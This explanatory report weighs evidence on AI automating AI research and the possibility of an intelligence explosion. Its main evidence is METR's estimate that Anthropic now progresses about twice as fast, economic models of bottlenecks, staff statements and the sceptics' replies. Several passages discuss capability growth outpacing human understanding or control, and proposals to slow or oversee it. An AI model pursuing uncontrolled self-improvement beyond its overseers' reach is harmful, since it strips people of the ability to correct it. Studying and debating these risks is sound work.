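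The same shift in spending supports opposite conclusions about σ, because the price of computation fell while the price of a frontier-scale experiment rose. The choice between these prices determines whether an explosion is possible in Whitfill and Wu's model. If σ is above 1, the usual condition applies and r only has to exceed 1. If σ is below 1, an explosion requires new ideas to get easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu consider that fairly implausible, since human researchers could then have set off an explosion without AI.

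Whitfill and Wu don't say which version is right, and their data are weak evidence for either. They had no figures for how much computing most of the companies used for research, so they took a report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research computing as on training in 2024 and applied that fraction to every company in every year. In the alternative version, this assumption keeps the number of frontier-scale experiments constant. That makes the estimate of how companies trade off researchers against experiments very unreliable, and Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that it could be badly wrong.

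A good reply to the bottleneck argument is that better software also lets the same chips run more experiments. If efficiency doubles, the company can run twice as many automated researchers and twice as many experiments of a given kind, so neither limits the other. But this works only if the experiments can stay the same size. If they have to keep up with the largest models, the efficiency gain makes those models more powerful but doesn't let the company run more frontier-scale experiments.

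The main disagreement is over whether small experiments show what will work in large models. Chan and colleagues note that researchers can already predict some results from very small tests, and that more research might improve those predictions. But Forethought's interviews suggest that some methods, such as training on human feedback, may work only in large models. Even if AI predicts large-scale results better than people do, the bottleneck disappears in Whitfill and Wu's model only if those predictions keep improving as the AI models grow.

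Data could be a bottleneck too. According to Chan and colleagues, text on the internet is on track to grow too slowly after 2028 to support even today's rate of progress. Companies partly avoid this problem in programming and mathematics, where a model can make its own attempts and learn from the ones that succeed. AI research suits this method fairly well, since AI agents can change some code, run it and see whether the change helped. In fields such as biology, where feedback is slow and expensive, AI might improve much less.

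### Kaplan's account of algorithmic progress

In December 2026, Anthropic published some evidence on how much of the recent improvement came from software. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, the company's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), writes that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that set new performance records. Kaplan adds that outsiders have usually overestimated how much computing the models took.

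This strengthens the case for a fast takeoff in two ways. Forethought's simulations assume that software produced about half of recent progress. If its share was larger, progress would slow less when the supply of chips stops growing. And if training runs grew less than outsiders thought, their growth can explain less of the measured gain in efficiency, so the bias that Davidson describes should be smaller.

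Kaplan also shows how much reinforcement learning can add after pre-training, which the usual estimates of software progress leave out. After pre-training, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet were almost equally good at predicting text, but the finished models scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. A measure of software progress based only on pre-training would show almost no improvement across the three models and give too low a value for r.

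However, Kaplan also calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. A company can train its final model with little computing power after using a great deal on the experiments that showed how to do it. Anthropic's researchers found these algorithms while the company's supply of chips was growing, so their success doesn't show how many they would have found with a fixed supply. To separate the researchers' contribution from that of the additional chips, Anthropic would have to publish how much computing power it used each year for experiments as well as for training.

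### Work that AI can't take over

The formula ties research effort to software quality only because it assumes that AI does all the research. If people still did 5% of the work at their old speed, Amdahl's law would limit research to 20 times its old pace, no matter how many automated researchers there were. The tasks most likely to stay with people are those that many of Field's interviewees expected to be hardest for AI, such as choosing what to investigate.

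This limit need not be permanent. Suppose the share of the work that people do halves every six months, falling from 20% to 2.5% in a year and a half. The maximum speed-up would rise from five times to 40 times, so progress could keep accelerating even if people never left the process entirely. Chan and colleagues cite a 2026 economics paper by Davidson, Korinek and others that reaches a similar conclusion. In its model, which covers both software and hardware, fast enough automation can in principle cause an explosion even while some tasks remain unautomated. But nobody has data on which tasks will remain or how much they would slow the rest, so the slowdown could turn out to be trivial or decisive.

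### Waiting for training runs

The last friction is time, because experiments take a while to finish and some discoveries depend on earlier ones. The Jones model has no limit on how much work researchers can do in parallel, so in the model enough of them could produce any amount of progress at once. Ho and Whitfill find this implausible, and say that even infinitely many copies of Alec Radford, a leading AI researcher, couldn't make infinite progress in five minutes.

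The 17-month calculation leaves out training time, though a large training run can take three months or more. From the third doubling onwards, each doubling takes less than three months, and the ninth takes about 16 days. The formula assumes that every improvement takes effect immediately, as if the company could replace all its automated researchers with better ones every day.

If improved systems instead joined the workforce only once every three months, with everything else the same, the tenfold speed-up would take about 27 months rather than 17. Progress would still accelerate, because each new generation would incorporate everything that the previous one discovered during the wait.

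Companies could also shorten the wait by improving a model after its main training, or by using more efficient algorithms to reach a given level of ability in a shorter run. If a three-month run needed only a tenth as much computing, it could finish in nine days. But companies would be tempted to use the gain to train a more powerful model instead, which would still take three months. Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how far either method could go, and they know of no direct evidence on how much training time would slow the loop.

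### The number that divides fast and slow forecasters

Two forecasters who agree about diminishing returns could still predict different takeoff speeds because they disagree about chips. Ho and Whitfill consider a middle case (σ = 1) where neither researchers nor computing power is indispensable and each has a fixed weight. They give computing a weight of about two-thirds, which leaves one-third for labour. They base this on computing's rough share of research spending, since a sensible company should spend more on whatever contributes more. With these weights, if AI doubles the labour and the chips stay the same, research effort rises by only 26%.

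This adjustment divides r by three, which puts all of Ho and Whitfill's central estimates below 1. Even the top of the range for language models would fall from 3.21 to 1.07.

Others give labour more weight. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a model by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt that weights labour at 0.55 and computing at 0.45. It responds to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which attributes about 80% of Anthropic's recent acceleration to AI. A company has good reason to buy more chips for experiments when its researchers become more productive. When Tadepalli allows for that, AI's own share falls below 50%.

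The next table uses Chan and colleagues' values of λ and β and their first doubling time of 4.5 months, and changes only the weight on labour. The supply of chips stays fixed.

| Weight on labour | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (chips never hold research back) | 0.76 times | 18 months |
| 0.72 | The same | 3 years 9 months |
| 0.55 (Greenblatt's model) | 1.18 times | 9 years |
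| 0.33 (Ho and Whitfill) | 1.46 times | 35 years |

A forecaster who expects a software-driven explosion has to set the weight above 0.72, or argue that better software will multiply experiments as well as researchers. Lowering the weight to one-half is enough to predict that the software loop will die out, even with every other number in the calculation unchanged. The available evidence is consistent with both positions. Computing's share of spending suggests a low weight, but that share comes from companies with human researchers, and nobody knows whether much better researchers would need as many experiments.

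The other settings affect the size of an explosion more than whether one happens. Someone forecasting a fast takeoff would probably choose a large jump in the pace of progress on the day of full automation, and distant limits to software efficiency. Someone forecasting a slow takeoff would choose a small jump and near limits, and would expect people to keep some of the work for years. As the earlier example with r = 0.7 shows, a large initial jump can produce several years' worth of progress in a short time even when the loop is fizzling. A forecaster who is unsure about r might therefore do better to estimate the size of that jump.

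Some of these numbers are measurable. Ho and Whitfill suggest giving researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and comparing how much each group improves an algorithm. If the groups with few chips did almost as well, labour should get a high weight in the model. They also propose testing how often methods that work in small training runs still work in large ones. Davidson asks companies to publish how well their newest algorithms perform with the previous year's computing power, which would remove the bias that growing training runs introduce. Chan and colleagues want to know how companies divide their research spending between people, experiments and running AI researchers. Outsiders could run small versions of the proposed experiments, but very few organisations have enough chips for a frontier training run, which is what it takes to test whether the results hold at the frontier.

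## Company figures and staff statements in 2026

The companies that build frontier models hold most of the data that could settle these disputes. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI published some of it, and Anthropic let METR inspect more. Over a thousand employees of frontier companies also signed a statement about automated AI research. This evidence is fairly good for judging how much of the research AI now does, but weaker for judging how much faster the research is going.

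### Anthropic's two percentages

Chan and colleagues report that AI wrote over 80% of the code that engineers merged into Anthropic's shared codebase in May 2026, up from low single digits in January 2025. The figure excludes discarded drafts and doesn't measure who decided what the code should do or whether it was worth writing.

The share of code written by AI can rise without anyone working faster. If an engineer used to write 100 lines a day, and AI now writes 80 of them while the engineer checks its work, the share goes from zero to 80% and output stays the same. Output at Anthropic, which is measured separately, has grown to roughly eight times as much code per engineer as before 2025. If people still wrote 20% of that code, each would be writing 1.6 times as much by hand as before, yet Chan and colleagues report that some staff at leading companies delegate all their coding. AI's true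 share is probably closer to 90%, which is consistent with "over 80%".

Anthropic also reports that AI completed 26% of the company's R&D work in August with only high-level supervision, up from 1% in March. This figure covers research as well as code. Anthropic evidently grades work by how much AI contributed, since it reports that AI was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of the work. Chan and colleagues don't say whether the 26% refers to tasks, hours or something else.

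The productivity gain depends heavily on whether the 26% is a share of tasks or of working time. If AI does 26% of the tasks, but those tasks used to take 10% of people's time, people become only 1.1 times as productive. If AI does work that used to take 26% of their time, they become about 1.35 times as productive. Neither calculation includes useful work AI might do that nobody would otherwise have had time for. Some of the increase since March may come from staff learning to trust AI with work it could already do.

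### More code and more research

Redwood Research, a non-profit that works on AI safety, was sceptical of such figures before Anthropic published them. In October 2025 it guessed that even if AI wrote 90% of a company's code, engineers would be less than twice as productive, because AI lets people easily produce a lot of code that has very little value.

Thomas Kwa reached a higher estimate in a July note for METR (2026), using the eightfold rise in code. In a standard economic formula, more code can partly make up for less of everything else. If coding used to take half of a researcher's time, the researcher becomes 8^0.5, or about 2.8, times as productive under this formula. All of Kwa's models gave more than a twofold gain.

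The figure might be lower if research needed code and other work in fixed proportions. Even instant coding could then only double a researcher's output, which would require only twice as much code, so most of the new code in an eightfold rise would be unnecessary. Kwa assumes instead that each line is as good as one written before 2025, which Redwood Research doubted. Others at METR disagree with his conclusion, and one reader objected that easier coding might let a team test more ideas without finding good ones more often.

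Asking people directly gives lower numbers. In a survey of technical staff, METR (2026) found that the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI tools, but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on the measure. Answering identically worded questions about each date, respondents estimated that AI tools multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026, and predicted 2.5 for March 2027. METR tentatively doubts that the gains are that large.

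### OpenAI's reports

OpenAI and Google describe AI's role in their research mostly in words rather than figures. According to Chan and colleagues, OpenAI reports that nearly every part of the company uses AI, including agents that run code to train, evaluate and secure future models. Google reports using it in almost all work that involves code, technical design or research ideas, "to different degrees depending on the task". These descriptions show how widely staff use AI, but very little about how much they gain from it.

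OpenAI's test results are more informative. GPT-6 fails some of the company's research debugging tasks, which experienced researchers can complete in hours or days. Owen's interviewees had put debugging among the easier parts of research to automate, so these failures are a reason not to assume that AI will take over tasks in a predictable order. A single bug that only a person can find may also hold up an entire project. But Chan and colleagues say only that GPT-6 fails "some" of the tasks and give no failure rate, so the results don't show that AI is bad at debugging in general.

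### METR's estimate of the speed-up

METR's November report on Anthropic is the most direct attempt so far to measure the acceleration. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training computing, staff numbers and AI use. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) adds that the METR staff did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models.

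The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how fast the score had risen since October 2025 with how fast it rose between March 2024 and October 2025.

| Basis of the estimate | Pace since October 2025, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, main analysis | 1.9× (95% interval 1.5× to 2.8×) |
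| Anthropic's models, other reasonable analyses | 1.1× to 2.9× |
| Models from all developers | 1.4× |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2×, though 1.3× or 3× would not be surprising |

METR offers two explanations for why the figure is lower when all developers are included. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would exaggerate the change, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are. The benchmarks also have few hard questions left, which makes recent progress more difficult to measure.

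Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that Anthropic's public models alone could suggest a single jump, at Mythos, with no lasting change in pace. The acceleration becomes clear only when the unreleased models are included, so outsiders would have had trouble seeing it.

The meaning of "twice as fast" depends on the baseline. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index began rising 90% faster in April 2024, about when METR's baseline begins. If that finding and METR's estimate of a 1.4-fold speedup for all developers are both right, frontier progress is now about 2.7 times as fast as it was in 2022 and 2023. But the 2024 acceleration roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models and more reinforcement learning, long before AI wrote most of the code. Progress can evidently almost double in speed without automated research, so a faster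 trend alone doesn't show that the feedback loop is responsible.

METR's guess that AI causes about 80% of the current acceleration is therefore as important as the speed-up, and harder to check. It implies that AI accounts for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9 in the main estimate, which gives the factor of 1.7 that the AI Futures Project used. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It thinks other factors probably helped start the acceleration in late 2025, but that AI was mostly responsible for it by the autumn. This requires the other factors to have faded as AI's contribution grew, which is plausible because AI improved a great deal during the year, but the published data aren't enough to confirm it.

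METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely by itself, though researchers saw "signs of life". It found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year.

### The missing evidence

Readers have to take much of this on trust, because Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public. METR writes that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the information could help other AI developers go faster. The redactions cover estimates of algorithmic progress, details of bottlenecks and forecasts for future models. Researchers would need similar information to estimate the returns to research effort. According to Axios, Anthropic had promised in May to give more detailed information about how AI tools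 had sped up its work.

Even an outsider with the full report might disagree with the 80% figure. METR notes that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to combine it.

METR took no payment from Anthropic but used the company's models for free. One METR team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions. Partway through METR's work, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between safety and capabilities, before METR had reached any conclusion on it.

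Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public that month, according to the Associated Press article *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026), and investors might like to hear about fast progress. But the company also had a reason to report a number below two, because its safety policy has a threshold at which AI makes progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much.

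In an August report, Anthropic said AI was speeding up its research by less than a factor of two. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), a private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it also called it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. For a forecaster, the difference between 1.97 and 2 is trivial next to a range of 1.3 to 3. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thinks those models may already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

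### From twice the progress to ten times the labour

Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calls the report the most important news about AI risk in the last couple of years. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the project and saw only the public report. Cotra argues that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more than a factor of two.

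Progress comes from better algorithms and larger training runs. If training runs have kept growing at the same rate, algorithms must have improved more than twice as fast for the overall rate of progress to double. For example, if algorithms used to provide half of all progress, they would have to improve three times as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three times to allow for uncertainty about the speed-up and how much of it is due to AI.

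Finding better algorithms takes both researchers and experiments. If the two matter equally and the supply of chips for experiments grows as before, doubling the speed of algorithmic progress takes four times as much labour, and tripling it takes nine times as much. Faster progress also uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so Cotra raises the estimate to about ten times. By this she means that each researcher does ten times as much thinking per day, which is worth more than hiring ten times as many people.

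Cotra notes that Anthropic staff informally report a gain of about twelve times from internal models. The agreement is encouraging, but self-reports are weak evidence. Redwood Research responded to an earlier staff survey in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, complaining that Anthropic hadn't disclosed what it asked or how long people spent answering.

The calculation is also sensitive to the weight given to labour. The four-to-nine range becomes 3.5 to 7.4 with Greenblatt's weight of 0.55, and 8 to 27 with Ho and Whitfill's weight of one-third.

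Cotra warns that the acceleration could compound, and that simple extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. But the same arithmetic gives some reason to doubt this. If algorithms used to provide half of all progress, quadrupling the overall pace would require algorithms to improve seven times as fast, which would take 49 times the labour even before discoveries get harder. Whether AI can supply that much labour depends on how quickly each improvement in AI increases its contribution to research, which can't be determined from a single estimate of the current speed-up.

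METR's result surprised some people much more than others. Mowshowitz reports that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Mowshowitz changed his own forecasts only slightly, because six weeks earlier Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, and staff at the companies had been warning of faster progress all year. Outsiders who discounted those warnings because the companies had something to sell have more reason to believe them after METR's report.

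### Jack Clark's forecast

In his May essay *Automating AI Research*, Clark explained why he forecasts at least a 60% chance that AI will be able to build its own successor by the end of 2028. He doesn't expect this in 2026, but thinks someone might demonstrate it with a weaker model within a year or two. A frontier model would be harder, because it costs far more and depends on the work of many people.

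The essay's evidence is mostly benchmarks:

- In a test of reproducing published results from a paper's code, the best score rose from about 21.5% in September 2024 to 95.5% in December 2025.
- In a task to make a small model's training run faster, Anthropic's models went from a 2.9-fold improvement in May 2025 to 52-fold in April 2026. A person would need four to eight hours to achieve a fourfold improvement.
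- In a test of improving small open models by further training, the best AI systems scored 25–28%, about half of the 51% for versions that human researchers had trained.

Clark concludes that AI can already do much, perhaps all, of AI engineering, but he is less sure about research. He thinks a weakness in research may not matter much, because the field advances mainly by making a system larger, finding out what breaks and fixing it, and ideas as important as the transformer are rare. In May he thought AI could not yet invent radical new ideas. He cited a project in which an AI system attempted about 700 open mathematical problems and produced 13 solutions, only one of which the mathematicians found interesting. AI's record in mathematics has become far stronger since then, so his doubt about its creativity now looks too cautious.

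Clark's argument supports the automation of AI research better than it supports an intelligence explosion. He writes that AI systems without creativity could still improve themselves, but more slowly than systems with new ideas. In June he told Axios that AI progress would speed up in the coming years, but did not say by how much (*Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors*, 2026).

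Clark also says his reasoning comes mainly from public information. Anyone can examine the same benchmarks, so there is little reason to trust his 60% estimate because he works at Anthropic, or to dismiss it because he has a financial interest.

### The employees' statement

*Pacing the Frontier*, which had 1,171 signatories in July 2026, asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately slow automated AI development. The signatories did not ask for an immediate slowdown. They explained that competitive pressure discourages each company and country from slowing down alone.

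The statement is cautious about speed. It says it is hard to predict how much automated research will accelerate progress, "but there is a real risk that capability development rapidly accelerates" beyond people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. Signatories could put that risk at 5% or 90% and still agree with this wording. The statement also says only that the leading companies believe automation could be close, so an employee can sign without sharing that belief.

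The 76 personal comments show how much the signatories' opinions differ. Leo Gao of OpenAI describes a race towards an intelligence explosion and compares it to a runaway nuclear chain reaction. Laura Weidinger of Google begins with "if it's true that AI will be as transformational as electricity" and argues for introducing AI carefully. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed partly to make it widely known that coordination may be needed. Of these three, only Gao clearly describes runaway self-improvement.

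### The paper by Chan and colleagues

Alan Chan and 21 co-authors made stronger claims in a paper they published in September 2026. Three of them, Andrew Barto, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, have won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. The co-authors also include Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Jack Clark of Anthropic, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft and the Oxford philosopher Hilary Greaves.

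They write that AI is on track to automate most AI R&D within a few years, and possibly all of it. They say preliminary evidence suggests that an intelligence explosion "could" happen, but they give no probability. Their calculation of a tenfold speed-up assumes that no other bottlenecks appear. They accept Cunningham and colleagues' estimate that the feedback loop of AI improving AI is still too weak to sustain itself, but think newer systems are probably approaching that threshold.

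They mainly argue that the stakes justify preparing now. They want governments to consider requiring companies to report how far they have automated research, and to develop ways to limit the pace if necessary. Olson (2026), in *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"*, notes that they consider an intelligence explosion far from certain. Someone who thinks one is unlikely could still support these measures as a precaution.

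Co-authors usually take more responsibility for a text than signatories do, so the paper is better evidence than a signed statement that its authors take the mechanism seriously. But 22 people can agree that something could happen more easily than they can agree on a numerical estimate, and the paper doesn't show how much their estimates would differ.

### People who did not sign

These documents come from overlapping groups. Clark signed the statement, co-wrote the paper, and wrote the May essay. He and Marina Favaro also wrote Anthropic's June article on AI that builds itself. Pachocki and Dawn Song appear on both the statement and the paper. Song is listed at Berkeley on the paper and at Meta on the statement. Counting each document as a separate group of experts would count some people several times.

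The statement shows that concern about rapid acceleration extends well beyond a few safety specialists. The signatories include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. Their support probably made it easier for staff to sign, and may have pressured some who were unsure.

The statement can't show what most employees think. Its 1,171 signatories are "employees", not necessarily researchers, and it doesn't give how many people had the chance to sign. Some people may not have signed because they thought an intelligence explosion was impossible, distrusted the US government with such tools, wanted an immediate halt instead, or never saw the invitation. An anonymous survey of a few hundred randomly chosen researchers at these companies, with a question about how much faster they expect progress to become, would provide more information about their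 forecasts than another thousand signatures.

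## The skeptics' case and the replies to it

Most prominent sceptics of a fast takeoff now accept that AI helps to build AI, but they disagree with different parts of the forecasters' argument. In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, the philosopher Dan Williams (2026) divides the view shared by many people in AI safety into three predictions: AI will soon do most AI research and make it dramatically faster; this will quickly produce systems far more capable than any person; and those systems will transform the world very shortly after they arrive.

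Someone who rejects only the prediction about the world still expects an intelligence explosion. *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* similarly separates how fast models improve from how fast society changes, because the effects on society depend mostly on adoption.

### Open-ended research by AI agents

AI agents are already good at research tasks that a program can score, such as making a small model train faster. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested them on work that no program can score. They gave an agent the central question of an unpublished paper and asked the researchers who wrote the paper to grade the result as conference reviewers would. They call this a shadow evaluation. Because the paper was unpublished, the agent couldn't look up the answer or remember it from training. The graders had spent months on the same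 question.

Both questions came from papers submitted to the 2026 NeurIPS conference. One was about the "personas" that language models adopt and how far developers can control them. The other was about how to detect that the data in a table has drifted from what a model expects. The agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. For each question, it had six days, $3,000 for its running costs, a further budget for chips, and full web access.

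The graders rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agent had done all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, and its first ideas resembled those of the human authors. But it tested them on small or artificial datasets, gave up the most ambitious ones within ten hours, and never started again. In the paper on tables, it tried a few signals that failed and concluded that no signal of that kind could work, a conclusion that Viet Nguyen, one of the human authors, called "a huge leap".

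An AI reviewer also criticised the agent's drafts. It never recommended acceptance and raised many of the problems that the human graders later found. The agent mostly responded by adding caveats. It finished both projects with more than half of its $3,000 unspent.

Before seeing any results, twelve of the study's co-authors gave a median 30% chance of a "weak accept" or better, so the rejections were not very surprising. But nine of the eleven who answered a question about engineering expected the agent to get stuck on errors it couldn't fix, and it hardly ever did. Many of the researchers Field and colleagues interviewed had expected this pattern, with AI able to carry out research before it can judge what is worth doing.

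Two rejections are weak evidence about how often agents fail, since an agent that succeeded on half of such questions would still fail twice in a row a quarter of the time. How the agent failed is more informative, because Kirgis and colleagues repeated the question about tables with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and saw most of the same mistakes. Sol did find realistic data, but it spent its entire $3,000 budget in just over two days.

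The study has other weaknesses, which Kirgis and colleagues set out themselves:

- The graders knew that an AI system had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question.
- A software fault forced the agent to restart 14 times in one project and five times in the other, and it lost some of its working memory each time.
- Some members of the core team are known for thinking that runaway self-improvement is unlikely to come soon.
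- They couldn't test Anthropic's Fable 5, because Anthropic had deliberately limited its abilities in frontier AI research.

Companies have also released stronger models since then, so the results describe what agents could do in the middle of 2026.

Even a low success rate might speed up research. If one attempt in ten produced a good paper, each good paper would cost at most $30,000 plus the chips for experiments. But if people had to pick out the good paper from the nine bad ones, they would lose much of the time they had saved. A reliable AI reviewer would solve this problem. Kirgis and colleagues can't tell whether they had one, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejects everything would have looked just as accurate.

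### Whether success in mathematics carries over

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel spent a year and a half arguing that current models learn too poorly to be very productive. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) now expects superintelligence by 2030, possibly as early as 2027. AI's progress in mathematics was an important reason he changed his mind. In 2024 a leading model could barely solve any problems from a high school competition. In 2026 an OpenAI system took 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium Prize question about the equations of fluid flow. AI has also produced hundreds of other results that leading mathematicians and computer scientists had sought for decades.

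Toby Ord, a philosopher, objects that there is still very little evidence that AI can "ask powerful questions" or open up new fields of mathematics. Patel replies that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without that ability. He adds that the ability matters less in AI research than in mathematics. AI companies mainly want a method that works, whether or not anyone knows why, while mathematicians mainly want to understand things and often value a solved problem for the theory that comes out of it.

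Patel's example is the transformer. Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher, thinks someone could have invented it two years earlier, and many researchers had already identified one of its main components. An AI system that kept combining known ideas and testing the results might have found it without needing a deep new question.

This is a good reply to the complaint that agents lack creativity, but it doesn't address the poor judgement in the shadow evaluations. A proof checker rejects a bad proof at once, whereas nothing stopped the agent from treating a failed test on a tiny dataset as conclusive. In a related objection to Patel, Cindy Wu argues that someone first has to define a measure of success that a system can't game, and that this is most of the work of building AGI.

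*Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) suggests several measures, including how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen, how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game, and whether a system trained only on texts from before 1700 could work out general relativity.

How well a model predicts unseen text is easy to measure, but it doesn't reflect the gains from later training, as Kaplan's figures for three Claude models showed. The general relativity test would be much harder to game, but each attempt requires training a new model from scratch, so an automated researcher couldn't run it thousands of times to see which small change helped.

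Wu also thinks that improving AI takes costly data and training environments. Patel assumes AI will produce these. He paid for an experiment on this, using chips that cost between $10,000 and $100,000. He and Jerry Han, a student at Princeton, compared public datasets and model designs from 2019 to 2026, and found that better data explained more of the progress in pre-training than better designs did. Most of the improvement in data came from cleverer filtering and artificial text. Machine-learning researchers can do both without expert knowledge of any other field, so automated researchers might be able to as well. But the experiment leaves out training after pre-training, which may depend more on outside experts.

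How much this dispute matters depends on how much of the work at frontier companies resembles the research in a conference paper. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much of it does. In July OpenAI announced that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped with the later training of a smaller model and saved researchers several weeks. If most gains come from work like that, which has a clear target, agents that can't write a decent conference paper could still speed up progress a great deal.

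The objection about quality is therefore consistent with a later acceleration if agents' judgement improves. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton who worked on the shadow evaluations with Kapoor, leaves their results out of his own case against an intelligence explosion because agents may soon overcome these limits.

### More activity than output

Narayanan bases that case on the difference between using AI and making progress. Responding to Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI now leads, he writes that handing tasks to AI, automating them, automating a whole process and progressing faster are all different things, and that self-improvement and an intelligence explosion are further steps. He cites software engineering as a precedent. Many companies now have AI write nearly all their code, but they still need engineers, they release software only moderately faster,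 and it is unclear whether users are better off.

MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026) reports a measurement of this gap. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, which works out to about 19% more releases for each doubling of activity. Downloads did not rise to match.

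Code per engineer at Anthropic has risen eightfold, which is three doublings. If the same ratio holds for AI research, and each doubling raises productivity by 19%, engineers would be 1.7 times as productive, well below the 2.8 times in Kwa's calculation. The comparison is rough because a research team needs working experiments more than finished products, and because 180% is the top of the range that Demirer, Musolff and Yang found.

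Figures from OpenAI show an even larger gap. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, the futurist and novelist Ramez Naam (2026) points out that token use per researcher there grew 124-fold, while experiments per researcher grew by only 60%. On that basis, ten times the tokens would produce roughly 25% more experiments.

The number of experiments may understate the benefit, because a shortage of chips limits how many a company can run, however good its agents are. Agents could also be helping researchers choose better experiments. But Naam's comparison is a good reason not to treat AI use as evidence of acceleration. Patel makes this mistake when he cites OpenAI's heaviest users, whose spending on coding agents rose over the summer from around $1,000 a day to more than $7,000. That spending would be the same if most of the agents' work were useless.

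METR's report on Anthropic is the best reply to this objection because METR measured how capable the models were. They improved about twice as fast as before, so not all the extra activity was wasted. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) is wary of the report because of METR's close ties to the industry, the redactions and Anthropic's coming share sale. These concerns cast more doubt on METR's guess about how much of the speedup AI caused than on the speedup itself. METR also found a smaller acceleration across all developers.

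Narayanan's deeper worry is that AI could slow science down even if it does well on benchmarks, because people who use the same few models will tend to have the same ideas. By most measures, science as a whole has already slowed down while individual scientists have become more productive. Real progress becomes clear only in retrospect, so a company could spend years optimising the wrong thing. He says it is probably too early to tell whether this is happening in AI research. If it is, automating that research would speed up progress less than benchmark scores suggest, and might not speed it up at all.

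### A loop that dies out

Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, accepts that AI is improving itself and expects progress to be incredibly fast compared with nearly any other technology, but he denies that the process will run away. He estimates from current data that the feedback loop would have to be five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself.

If the loop has a fifth of the necessary strength, each improvement leads to a fifth of another, which leads to a twenty-fifth of another, and so on. The total comes to 1.25 improvements, so the loop adds 25% to the progress people and new chips would make without it. At a tenth of the necessary strength, it adds 11%.

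Naam's model comes from the paper by Cunningham and colleagues, which also found that the loop was too weak to sustain itself, so the two estimates support each other less than they seem to. Two of the paper's authors work at METR, as METR (2026) notes, so the disagreement between Naam and METR is narrower than their headlines suggest.

They do disagree about the current pace. In September Naam saw no sign that AI progress was accelerating, but six weeks later METR found a clear one. METR's figures imply that AI accounts for about 0.7 of Anthropic's 1.9-fold pace. If so, the pace would be about 1.2 without AI, and AI adds nearly 60% to it. In the simple picture above, the loop would then have more than a third of the strength it needs to sustain itself, which is two to four times Naam's estimate but still well short. METR's result doesn't refute Naam, though, because a batch of good new tools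 can also raise the pace for a while without strengthening the loop.

The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas accept that progress has sped up but reach a similar conclusion. Smith (2026) reports in *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* that they find each unit of progress has taken more resources than the last, and that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find.

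All these estimates describe the loop while people still do much of the research. Naam is right that full automation wouldn't eliminate diminishing returns. But it would strengthen the loop, because each advance in AI would speed up all of the research instead of a share of it. If that share is about a fifth today, this change alone could bring a loop that is five times too weak close to sustaining itself. Naam says his conclusion should change as the data do.

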